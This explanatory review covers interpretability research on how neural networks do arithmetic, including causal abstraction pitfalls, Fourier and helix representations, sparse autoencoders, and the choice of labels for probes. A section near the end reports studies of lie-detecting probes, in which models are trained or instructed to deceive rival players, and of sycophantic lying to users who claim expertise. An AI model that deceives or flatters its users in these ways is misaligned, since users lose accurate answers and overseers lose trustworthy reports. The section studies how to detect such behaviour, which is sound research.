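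The reason is that the map could act as a huge lookup table. Every problem has its own activation, so the table can identify the base and source problems. For each pair, it can then supply an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer. Such a table could make any adding network appear to carry, even if the network used another method.

The proof does not show that gradient descent will find this table, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested whether it does. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to Pythia language models with random weights, even though these models could not do the task.

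Linear maps were more informative. Their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task, though they sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy. With linear maps, some variables also looked much harder to find in the last layer of a small network that compared pairs of inputs. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps, so a claim about where a network stores a variable can depend on the type of map.

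Accuracy fell from perfect to low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, which suggests that the map had memorised the names it was trained on.

However, testing on new inputs does not expose every misleading match. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained their richer map to make a review's topic control its sentiment, so that food counted as negative and entertainment as positive, whatever the adjectives were. The map still worked on nouns and adjectives absent from training. A map can generalise well because the two directions it joins both exist in the network, even if the network itself never connects them.

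Arad and colleagues compare this difficulty with the older problem of probes that learn a task themselves and call for more controls on non-linear maps.

### Several algorithms can fit one network

A match may also fail to identify a unique algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate part. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

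Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. These algorithms give the same output but have different intermediate variables. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found that both matched the network perfectly under interventions, each in more than one place.

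Starting from the network instead of an algorithm did not produce a unique explanation. Many different subsets of the network's connections computed XOR without error, and the neurons in a single subset could be interpreted in several consistent ways.

A researcher who tests only the carry algorithm on an adding network may therefore get a high score that another algorithm would have matched. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that one could accept any explanation that predicts or controls the network's behaviour. Someone who wants to know whether the network carries needs a stricter standard, because "it computes a carry" and "it combines an approximate size with a last digit" are competing answers.

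Parasites are a separate problem because even if a researcher finds only one match between an algorithm and a network, that match could join two unrelated directions.

### The dispute over unused directions

The idea that a swap can exploit unrelated directions is older than the work on carries. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trace it to a 2024 exchange between two groups, both of which included Atticus Geiger.

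Makelov, Lange and colleagues described an *interpretability illusion* made from two directions at right angles. One separates the inputs but lies in the *null space*, the set of directions that don't affect the output. The other would affect the output but is dormant, meaning it doesn't vary on ordinary inputs. Swapping along a direction between them activates the dormant one, which makes the network appear to use the information in the null space. Makelov and colleagues considered such results unfaithful because the swap depends on the null space.

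Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can also lie partly in the null space. Suppose an early layer stores the carry in two numbers, as (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the next layer uses only the second. The direction from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) is then partly in the null space, because the first number has no effect. Swapping activations along that direction still changes the carry exactly as the network does.

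This reply makes a convincing case against using the null space as a test. The two cases differ in whether the number that affects the output already varies with the carry on ordinary inputs. It does in the reply's example but not in Makelov and colleagues' illusion, where it is dormant.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues accept that using the null space does not by itself invalidate a result. Their definition requires the two directions to be causally unrelated but does not require either to be inactive. A parasite can therefore produce an activation that the network also reaches on other inputs, so checking for unnatural activations may miss it.

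They also admit that "causally unrelated" is difficult to define inside a network. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in meaning, but in addition a carry should change the tens digit, so meaning can't rule out a causal link. The case against the carry in Llama therefore depends on the experiments, and the nine false algorithms are the hardest result for anyone defending the carry to explain.

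### Checks before reporting a carry

A study can avoid some of these errors by choosing problems for which each hypothesis predicts a different answer, as in the swap from 18 + 11 to 27 + 64. It also needs to score swaps that should change the answer separately from swaps that should not, because a swap that has no effect on the network would still pass the second kind of test.

The same search should then run under conditions where it ought to fail:

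- *False algorithms.* The carry controls an arbitrary change, such as adding or subtracting 3. The accuracy that matters is the margin by which the true algorithm beats the false ones.
- *Rival algorithms.* The search looks for other plausible variables, such as the whole units sum or the approximate size of the answer.
- *An untrained network.* A high score on random weights shows that the map is doing the work.
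- *New digits.* Some pairs of units digits appear only in the test, so the map cannot pass by memorising them.

If the carry still looks real, it can be tested further, because a carry can only be 0 or 1. The sum 18 + 11 has no carry, so setting its carry to 0 should leave the answer at 29. If moving further in the "no carry" direction lowers the answer to 19, that direction subtracts ten and does not behave like a carry.

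If the network uses the supposed carry, removing it should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81 and leave sums without a carry correct. If nothing changes, the researcher should repeat the removal across several later layers at once, in case the network has restored the carry from another copy.

The most direct check is to change the units digits so that a carry appears, keep the tens digits fixed, and measure the activation along the direction that controls the answer. If the network uses the carry there, the activation should move along that direction without any swap between problems.

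## What can be found in arithmetic networks without labelled quantities?

Researchers who search a network for a carry can find only a carry, or something they mistake for one. In *unsupervised discovery*, they instead look for regular structure in the network's activations or weights, without labelling the intermediate quantities, and then work out what the structure means. In arithmetic networks, they have found angles, waves and rough estimates that are not part of the written method.

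### Adding by rotation

The best-understood case is a small network that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to solve nearly all the others.

Their first clue came from a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. They applied it to each entry of the network's embedding vector, using the entry's values for inputs 0 to 112 as the list. An arbitrary table of embeddings would need waves of all 56 possible frequencies, but this one needed six, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five. The analysis required no labels except the order of the input numbers.

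For each frequency k, the network places the number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It can then add two numbers by adding their angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The same method works for the last digit of an ordinary sum, which is addition modulo 10. Each step around the circle is then 36°. In 7 + 5, the 7 is at 252° and the 5 is at 180°:

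| Number | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.31 | −0.95 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 |

The formulas give a cosine of (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31 and a sine of (−0.95)(−1) + (−0.31)(0) = 0.95. That point is at 72°, two steps from zero, so the digit is 2.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate c as cos(w(a + b − c)) for every frequency w and adds up the scores. In the example, the first wave gives the right digit, 2, a score of 1 and its neighbours, 1 and 3, a score of 0.81. A second wave that moves 108° per step also gives 2 a score of 1, but gives 1 and 3 a score of −0.31. With both waves, the total is 2 for the right digit and at most 0.5 for any other. Modulo 113, a single wave would separate the right answer from the next-highest candidate by less than 0.002, which explains why several frequencies help.

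A person doing this task on paper would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. The obvious label is therefore whether the total reaches 113, which acts like a carry. The rotating network does not need this quantity, because 7 and 120 are at the same angle. A probe might still have predicted the label, but this would not have revealed the network's method.

Nanda and colleagues tested their account in several ways. The output layer uses the MLP activations along ten directions, two per frequency, and the predicted sines and cosines explained 93–98% of the variance in those activations. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network's predictions clearly worse, while removing everything else from those scores cut the loss by 70%. This drop in loss is strong evidence for the account, because it means the parts left out of the explanation were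 not helping the network.

The discovery also helped explain *grokking*, the long delay between the network memorising its training pairs and beginning to solve new ones. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on new pairs was still poor. Performance then improved suddenly as the network lost what it had memorised.

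*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

### Two methods that share a circle

Finding a circle does not show how a network uses it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to their embeddings. The numbers usually lay on circles, both in a standard transformer and in a variant that gives every position the same fixed attention. But only the standard transformer added angles as just described, which Zhong and colleagues call the *clock* algorithm.

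The variant used another method, the *pizza* algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies towards 8 o'clock. Both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, and both sums equal 4 modulo 12. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line is closest to the midpoint.

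On a single circle, the pizza method can't determine the sum of two numbers that are opposite each other, like 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so the network should be less confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the variant but not in the standard transformer. When they kept only one of the variant's circles, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. Using several circles helps because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

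Zhong and colleagues then compared the variant's output scores with the formula for each algorithm, one circle at a time. The clock formula explained about 75% of the variance and the pizza formula about 99%. A researcher who knew only the clock might have accepted 75% as a reasonable fit. The difference a − b distinguishes the two methods. It has no role in addition, and nobody would have thought to label it before suspecting the pizza algorithm.

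When Zhong and colleagues varied the network's width and attention strength, the algorithm it learned switched sharply between clock and pizza. Some networks learned other solutions, arranging the numbers on lines or more complicated curves. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza are both versions of a more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. If so, they count as one method or two depending on how detailed the description is.

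### The number helix

Language models have to add without a modulus, so representing numbers on a circle is not enough. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for structure in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to the activations after the first layer. The strongest short-period waves repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. PCA showed that the activations for 0 to 99 also varied along a roughly straight line.

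A line combined with a circle makes a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the activation of a number a as a weighted combination of nine terms: a, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first three periods came from the data. They chose 100 partly because it was prominent and partly because we write numbers in base 10.

To test whether the model uses the helix, they patched the helix's reconstruction of a into a problem with a different first number and measured how much the logit of the correct answer for a rose. For comparison, they inserted the whole original activation, and a PCA reconstruction with as many dimensions as the helix has terms. The results for the best layer of GPT-J were:

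| Problem | Whole activation | PCA | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| x in x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

On addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it would work on any order. PCA did better on division, multiplication and the small equation, so the activations probably contain further structure that matters for those tasks.

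At the "=" sign, the activations fitted a helix for the sum a + b. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, Kantamneni and Tegmark traced three stages:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
2. The MLPs in layers 14–18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
3. The MLPs in layers 19–27 turn that helix into an answer.

As in Feucht and colleagues' account of Llama, the circle of 100 makes a separate carry unnecessary. The evidence is weakest for the second stage. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate the calculation and note that it could be one of several methods running together. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models. Feucht and colleagues later found 28 neurons in Llama's layer 18 that provide some of the missing evidence for this stage.

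### Learned dictionaries

Fourier analysis works when a quantity repeats at regular intervals. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as combinations of a few *features* from a learned dictionary, are more general. An SAE approximates the activation h by

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. In its simplest form, training learns the dictionary by minimising

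‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features. The strengths cannot be negative, and this penalty makes most of them zero on any one input. A *transcoder* is similar, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced all the MLPs of a model with a transcoder whose features can act across several layers. The resulting *replacement model* approximates the original. An *attribution graph* then shows which features contributed to a single answer and how strongly they influenced each other.

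Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, with a dictionary of 30 million features. For 36 + 59, the graph contained two paths:

| Stage | Path for rough size | Path for last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the second number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Combining both numbers | About 36 plus about 60 | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 |
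| Describing the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. This works whenever the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. The last-digit path uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, like the one people use. But the graph has no step that carries the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15 into the tens column.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1". They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same two paths. They think the model learned to describe addition from explanations in its training text and learned to add separately. A model's own account is therefore a poor guide to which quantities researchers should label.

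Claude 3.5 Haiku may still compute a carry that the graph does not show. Lindsey and colleagues remove the weaker contributions from their graphs, and say that even their successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A dictionary can reveal uses of arithmetic that nobody would have searched for and that a labelled dataset of plain sums would not include. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict that a measurement starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes ended at minute 45. It was active in references to the journal *Polymer* as well. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model can get the last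 digit of the year from 6 + 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model wrote 1998 instead of 1995.

### Are dictionaries better than neurons or probes?

Two newer studies suggest that researchers could have found much of this structure in ordinary neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the kinds of addition features the Anthropic researchers had described. It found, for example, a neuron in layer 21 for the last digit of the sum and one in layer 28 for the tens digit.

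*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined three public transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the features that contribute to the sum in layer 18 closely matched single neurons from the group that Feucht and colleagues had identified. Only these features had strong causal effects. Ablating their contributions cut accuracy on additions from 94.3% to 30.6%. The paper treats a weaker group of features, which match the neurons less well, as a by-product of transcoder training. In this case, the transcoders added little to what was already known from the neurons.

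Where labels are available, SAEs have not generally outperformed supervised probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained directly on activations, using 113 datasets from many subjects. It also tested the conditions in which SAEs seemed most likely to help, such as scarce training data, but ordinary logistic regression on the activations had the higher average score in every condition. This is not very surprising, because an SAE is trained to reconstruct activations in general and may discard information needed to predict a particular label.

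Other evaluations can make a dictionary look better than it is. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs that scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting positions. This comparison serves the same purpose as testing a probe on an untrained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists further problems, including duplicate features and dictionaries that change with the random starting values used in training.

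Researchers often select features whose activity correlates with a behaviour, then assume that changing those features will change the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested this assumption on four combinations of model and SAE. In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to name the language commonly spoken in Turkey. Removing the feature most associated with the answer had almost no effect, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403.

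Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer. A linear probe on the feature's activity got the direction right in 17–35% of cases. The gradient, which measures how the output responds to a very small change in the activation, got it right in 91–97%. The probe did badly partly because it read the feature only at the last token, so it predicted no change for features active elsewhere. For discovered features, as for labelled carries, what a probe can read from the network can therefore differ from what the network uses.

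### Learning the variables themselves

A dictionary may contain thousands of features, and researchers still have to group them into steps. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) tries to learn the steps directly. It uses an optimiser to learn a few high-level variables, called *factors*, instead of having researchers propose an algorithm and test it by causal abstraction.

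They trained five small networks to decide whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6. Each had three hidden layers of 32 neurons, 96 in total. For each network, the method then worked as follows:

1. Record all 96 neurons on 200,000 ordinary inputs.
2. Set one neuron at a time to a value it takes on some other input, and record how later neurons respond. Doing this 500 times per neuron adds 48,000 examples.
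3. Train a second model to predict the neurons, allowing them to influence each other only through a few factors. Each factor is calculated from some neurons and helps predict others in later layers.
4. Repeat with 60 different settings, and keep the version that best predicts new data while meeting the constraints.

The idea behind the third step is that many neurons probably do similar jobs. If 20 neurons affect later layers only through whether the number is even, one factor can replace all 20.

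Without further restrictions, the optimiser could split or mix factors without changing the predictions. Saulus and colleagues therefore require every factor to have *anchors*, meaning at least one neuron that influences only that factor and at least one that is influenced only by that factor. They prove that under this condition, there is only one way to divide a given pattern of influences between neurons into factors, apart from the order of the factors. The values of a factor are less certain, since doubling them all, for example, would make no difference.

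The method worked fairly well on artificial systems built to satisfy these assumptions. When the relationships were at least partly linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones.

For the divisibility networks, nobody knows the true factors, so Saulus and colleagues compared the learned ones with quantities they expected and with controls that should be irrelevant. Besides ordinary correlation, they used a dependence score that also detects curved relationships. It is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 for a perfect match. The overall score was 0.72 for the expected quantities and 0.07 for the controls. The best match for each quantity, averaged over the five networks, was:

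| Quantity | Correlation | Dependence score |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Divisible by 6 (the answer) | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Sum of all digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Control: divisible by 5 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Control: divisible by 7 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Control: divisible by 11 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Even the three highest individual scores average only 0.58, which is hard to reconcile with the overall score of 0.72. The match with the answer may also be a by-product of evenness. Half of all numbers are even and a sixth are divisible by 6, so the two properties have a correlation of 0.45. A factor with a correlation of 0.80 with evenness should therefore have a correlation of about 0.36 with the answer, even if it contained no other relevant information. The observed value was 0.37. The higher dependence score is consistent with some information about divisibility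 by 3, but evenness is the only step the method clearly recovered.

Its theory also assumes that researchers know the right number of factors. Saulus and colleagues tried two and three factors, a natural choice if one expects the network to check divisibility by 2 and by 3. They leave the effect of choosing the wrong number to future work. They also have not yet tested whether changing a learned factor changes the network's answers predictably.

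### What each approach assumes and what it can miss

Starting without labels does not mean starting without assumptions:

| Method | What researchers supply | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probe or distributed alignment search | The quantity and its value for every example | Any quantity they did not think of |
| Fourier analysis | The order of the inputs | Quantities that do not repeat regularly |
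| PCA | How many directions to keep | Quantities that cause little variation |
| SAE or transcoder | The size of the dictionary and how sparse it should be | Quantities that matter little for reconstruction |
| Learned factors | The number of factors, and interventions on neurons | Quantities without anchor neurons |

PCA could overlook a carry. Suppose a network stores the column sum and the incoming carry along two separate directions on the same scale. With random digits, the column sum has about 66 times the variance of the carry, so PCA would strongly favour the column sum, even though an error in either makes the answer wrong. An SAE has a similar bias if leaving out the carry barely affects its reconstruction. A probe for the carry avoids this problem because it can learn to ignore everything else.

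A labelled search, by contrast, can only find quantities that researchers have already thought to look for. Probing for carries would not have suggested that a network adds angles, and testing only for the clock algorithm would not have revealed the pizza algorithm. PCA can also show how a network arranges a quantity. In the multiplication networks, it showed that the carries form a ring, whereas a probe would only have shown that the carry could be decoded.

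The resources these methods need are harder to compare. Dalton trained each probe on at most 192 problems, while Saulus and colleagues needed 248,000 examples and 60 training runs to study a network with 96 neurons. A dictionary of 30 million features takes far more computing to train, but researchers train it only once. Lindsey and colleagues used the same dictionary to study addition, rhyming and medical diagnosis. Nanda and colleagues also say that their analysis of a one-layer network took a significant amount of manual work, and Lindsey and colleagues group related features by hand.

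### Where the labels come back

Researchers still need labels to work out what a discovered structure means. Nanda and colleagues found the waves without labels but needed the value of a + b to show that the MLP computes its sine and cosine. Kantamneni and Tegmark needed each problem's sum to fit a helix to the activations at the "=" sign.

Naming features also relies on labels. Lindsey and colleagues named features by plotting the activity of each one on a grid of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for sums near 92 forms a diagonal band, and a feature for sums ending in 5 forms evenly spaced diagonal lines. Recognising these patterns means using the sum and its last digit as labels, even if no one writes them down. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used explicit labels, such as (x + y) mod 10, and ranked neurons by how well their contribution to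 the answer matched them.

The two approaches differ in when researchers use labels and how many they need, and it often makes sense to combine them. Finding a circle can suggest a quantity nobody had considered. Researchers can then calculate it for every problem and test it with the same interventions they would use for a carry. They need fewer labels in advance this way, but they still have to know the task well enough to recognise what they have found.

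Recognition failed in the divisibility networks. A person would check divisibility by 3 by adding up the digits, but the learned factors matched that sum hardly better than they matched divisibility by 5, which should be irrelevant. Saulus and colleagues point out that the method may have missed a real step, or that the networks may use a shortcut that works only up to a million. Further labels could help to decide between these explanations. For example, evenness and divisibility by 5 both depend on the last digit, so a factor that stores part of the last digit would match both. Researchers can check for this by labelling every number with its last digit.

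## What can be done when nobody knows which variables to label?

Anyone can check whether 547 + 285 produces a carry from the units, but there is no comparable rule for whether a language model is deceiving its user, planning ahead or judging a statement to be true. Researchers who study these behaviours have to use a substitute label, and a probe can score perfectly by learning the substitute instead of the behaviour itself.

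### Deception: one label, two variables

Researchers can get labelled examples of lies for training a lie detector by telling a model to lie and using the instruction as the label. *Rift* (2026) did this with a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A linear probe trained on one subject separated lies from honest answers perfectly in the other two. But the prompts for lies and honest answers followed different templates, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

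Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which this kind of ambiguity can be worked out exactly. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival:

| Secret bit | Speaker | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ally | 0 |
| 1 | Ally | 1 |
| 0 | Rival | 1 |
| 1 | Rival | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be a truth probe or an answer probe, and its training data can't show which. The two labels are opposites in conversations with rivals.

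Jayabahu scored the probes by *AUROC*, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random example of a 1 than to a random example of a 0. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and an AUROC near 0 means the probe ranks the examples in reverse. In conversations with rivals, if a probe's AUROC for the secret bit is x, its AUROC for the prescribed answer must be 1 − x.

Some of the models learned to deceive because training rewarded false answers to rivals, while others only received an instruction to deceive. All scores are for rivals, on conversations held back from training:

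| Model | False answers to rivals | Truth probe trained on allies | Truth probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded, other training settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that Gemma still held the information, despite the probe's score of 0.006. That score also means that the probe predicted the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.994, so it is not enough to conclude that Gemma had learned to hide the truth. In the third row, the model gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the probe trained on allies still ranked the bit mostly correctly. The ambiguity in the labels therefore allows a probe to reverse but does not force it to.

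Two probes can also pass the same check but score very differently on other data. Jayabahu gave Llama instructions in 14 different wordings and compared a fixed probe with one retrained for each wording. For one wording, both probes scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, but with rivals the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the retrained one 0.080.

Training on both kinds of conversation is a good remedy when it is available, but it requires examples in which the researcher knows both that the model is deceiving and what the truth is. An auditor looking for unknown deception knows neither. The probes trained on both kinds also had about twice as many examples. Since the prompt states the secret bit, these probes may only be finding a stored copy of it. In a version where the model had to infer the bit, none of the tested models deceived reliably.

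### Truth: several labels under one name

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether a truth probe works under conditions other than those it was trained in. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. They added two kinds of lie:

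- *Sycophantic lying*. The model answers a science or maths question, then sees it again with a note from a user who claims expertise and prefers another answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, the new answer counts as a lie.
- *Expectation-inverted lying*. The prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person. A true statement now goes against what the user expects, so it counts as a lie.

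The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and logistic probes on layer 33, averaged over the tokens of each statement. Probes scored above 0.95 on new examples of the type of statement they were trained on, and also worked well on the other four types. They scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, so the model's activations did contain a direction that worked across conditions. Training on the narrower datasets had not found it. As in Jayabahu's game, a researcher has to know about a condition before including it in the training data.

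Both labels for lying are disputable. A model that changes its answer after hearing from a mathematician may be flattering the user, or it may be treating the mathematician's opinion as evidence. In the role-play, the label depends on whether lying means stating a falsehood or defying an expectation. Probes trained on the role-play data scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. If the label had been "true" instead of "honest", they would have scored about 0.72, because swapping the two classes turns a score of x into 1 − x.

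### Planning: no label for the moment of choice

Suppose a model writes a couplet whose second line ends in "rabbit", and a researcher wants to know when the model selected that word. The only exact label is the word it finally wrote. If "habit" had been the leading candidate until halfway through the line, every token before that point would still be labelled "rabbit".

A probe might also predict "rabbit" from the end of the first line because the rhyme and the topic make that word likely. The probe would then be working out the word instead of finding it in the network, like a carry probe that adds the digits. An intervention can show whether a candidate word influences the rest of the line, but the researcher first needs a candidate.

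### Othello: a known world with the wrong labels

Labels can be accurate but describe variables the network doesn't use. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board and flipping each other's discs. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. They then labelled every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. These results seemed to show that the network stored the board in a non-linear form.

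In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg relabelled "black" and "white" as "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then reached over 99% accuracy in the later layers. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so this description lets it use the same procedure for each.

A short calculation shows why the old labels seemed to need a non-linear probe. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. With 1 for black and −1 for white, the colour is

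colour = m × p

No weighted sum of m and p has the right sign in all four cases. A probe with a hidden layer can compute their product itself, so its success did not show that the network had computed it. A linear probe trained only on black's turns would have looked perfect, because "black" and "mine" are the same label on those turns. On white's turns, it would have given the wrong colour for every disc, much like the truth probe trained only on allies.

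A more recent experiment with sudoku had a similar outcome. A researcher trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles, written as the moves of a solving program, and probed it just after it read the starting digits. The obvious labels are the digits in the 81 cells, and linear probes predicted these with an average AUROC of 0.983. Probes for whether a digit was present in a given row, column or 3 × 3 box scored 1.0 for all 27 groups.

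The high score for cells may be a by-product of the groups. If an 8 is present in row 2, in column 6 and in the box where they cross, it is probably in the cell they share, but it could be elsewhere in each. The evidence that the groups also affected the output consists of a few worked examples. In one puzzle, the model was almost certain to write an 8 in row 2, column 6. After the researcher subtracted the direction for "row 2 contains an 8", other digits became more likely than 8 there.

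In both games, the first labels the researchers tried did not suit the network, even though they could list every fact about the position, and nobody has such a list for deception.

### What the list of variables leaves out

Finding "mine" and "theirs" in the Othello network shows that two proposed labels were good, but not that the network uses nothing else. Ying and colleagues ran into this *coverage problem* when studying how a model represents truth. They removed four directions that separated true from false statements in every dataset, then trained new probes on what was left. The new probes still did well on the type of statement they were trained on, but their accuracy fell towards chance on other types. Steering along these narrower directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. If they had stopped at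 the general direction, they would have missed the narrower ones, which had more influence on the output.

In arithmetic, researchers can estimate how much a proposed list of variables leaves out, for example by using it to predict the network's errors. The rule proposed by Quirke and Barez predicts about the right number of failures for their network, roughly 13,000 in a million additions. But the predicted failures may not be the ones that actually occur. If the two sets were unrelated, they would have only about 170 problems in common. A complete account should predict nearly every failure and the wrong answer the network gives, and any unexplained errors would point to a missing variable.

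Researchers can also keep only the proposed circuit and disrupt the rest of the network. Darade and Thorat's circuit for digits in other bases made roughly 40 times as many errors by itself as the whole network did, so the discarded links were helping the network get correct answers. Researchers can do the reverse and remove only the circuit. If the network still works, it has another route to the answer that the account does not describe.

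A third measure replaces activations with reconstructions built from the labels alone. If the proposed variables for a column are its column sum s and incoming carry c, the reconstruction is

ĥ(s, c) = the average activation over all problems with that s and c

If A is the network's accuracy with its own activations, A₀ its accuracy with one overall average in their place, and A₁ its accuracy with the reconstructions, the share of performance that the labels restore is

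(A₁ − A₀) / (A − A₀)

With accuracies of 99%, 10% and 80%, for example, this is 70/89, or 79%. The list was too short for Satariyan and colleagues' multiplication network, where inserting the average activation for a given carry worked no better than guessing because the average didn't represent any particular column sum.

The share of variance a reconstruction explains is a poor substitute for this test. A reconstruction that leaves out the carry can explain nearly all the variance, because the column sum varies much more than the carry. But if that omission led the network to add no carry, it would get the tens digit wrong in 45% of additions.

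Averages may also be unlike any activation the network normally produces. Researchers can avoid this by swapping whole activations between problems with the same labels. For example, the tens columns of 341 + 232 = 573 and 152 + 626 = 778 both have a column sum of 7 and no incoming carry. If the network uses only those two variables at the position where it predicts the tens digit, swapping the activations there should leave the digit at 7. If the digit changes, the network is using something other than these two variables. Researchers also need to check that a swap between problems with different labels does change the digit, because if it doesn't, the activation at that position may not affect the answer at all.

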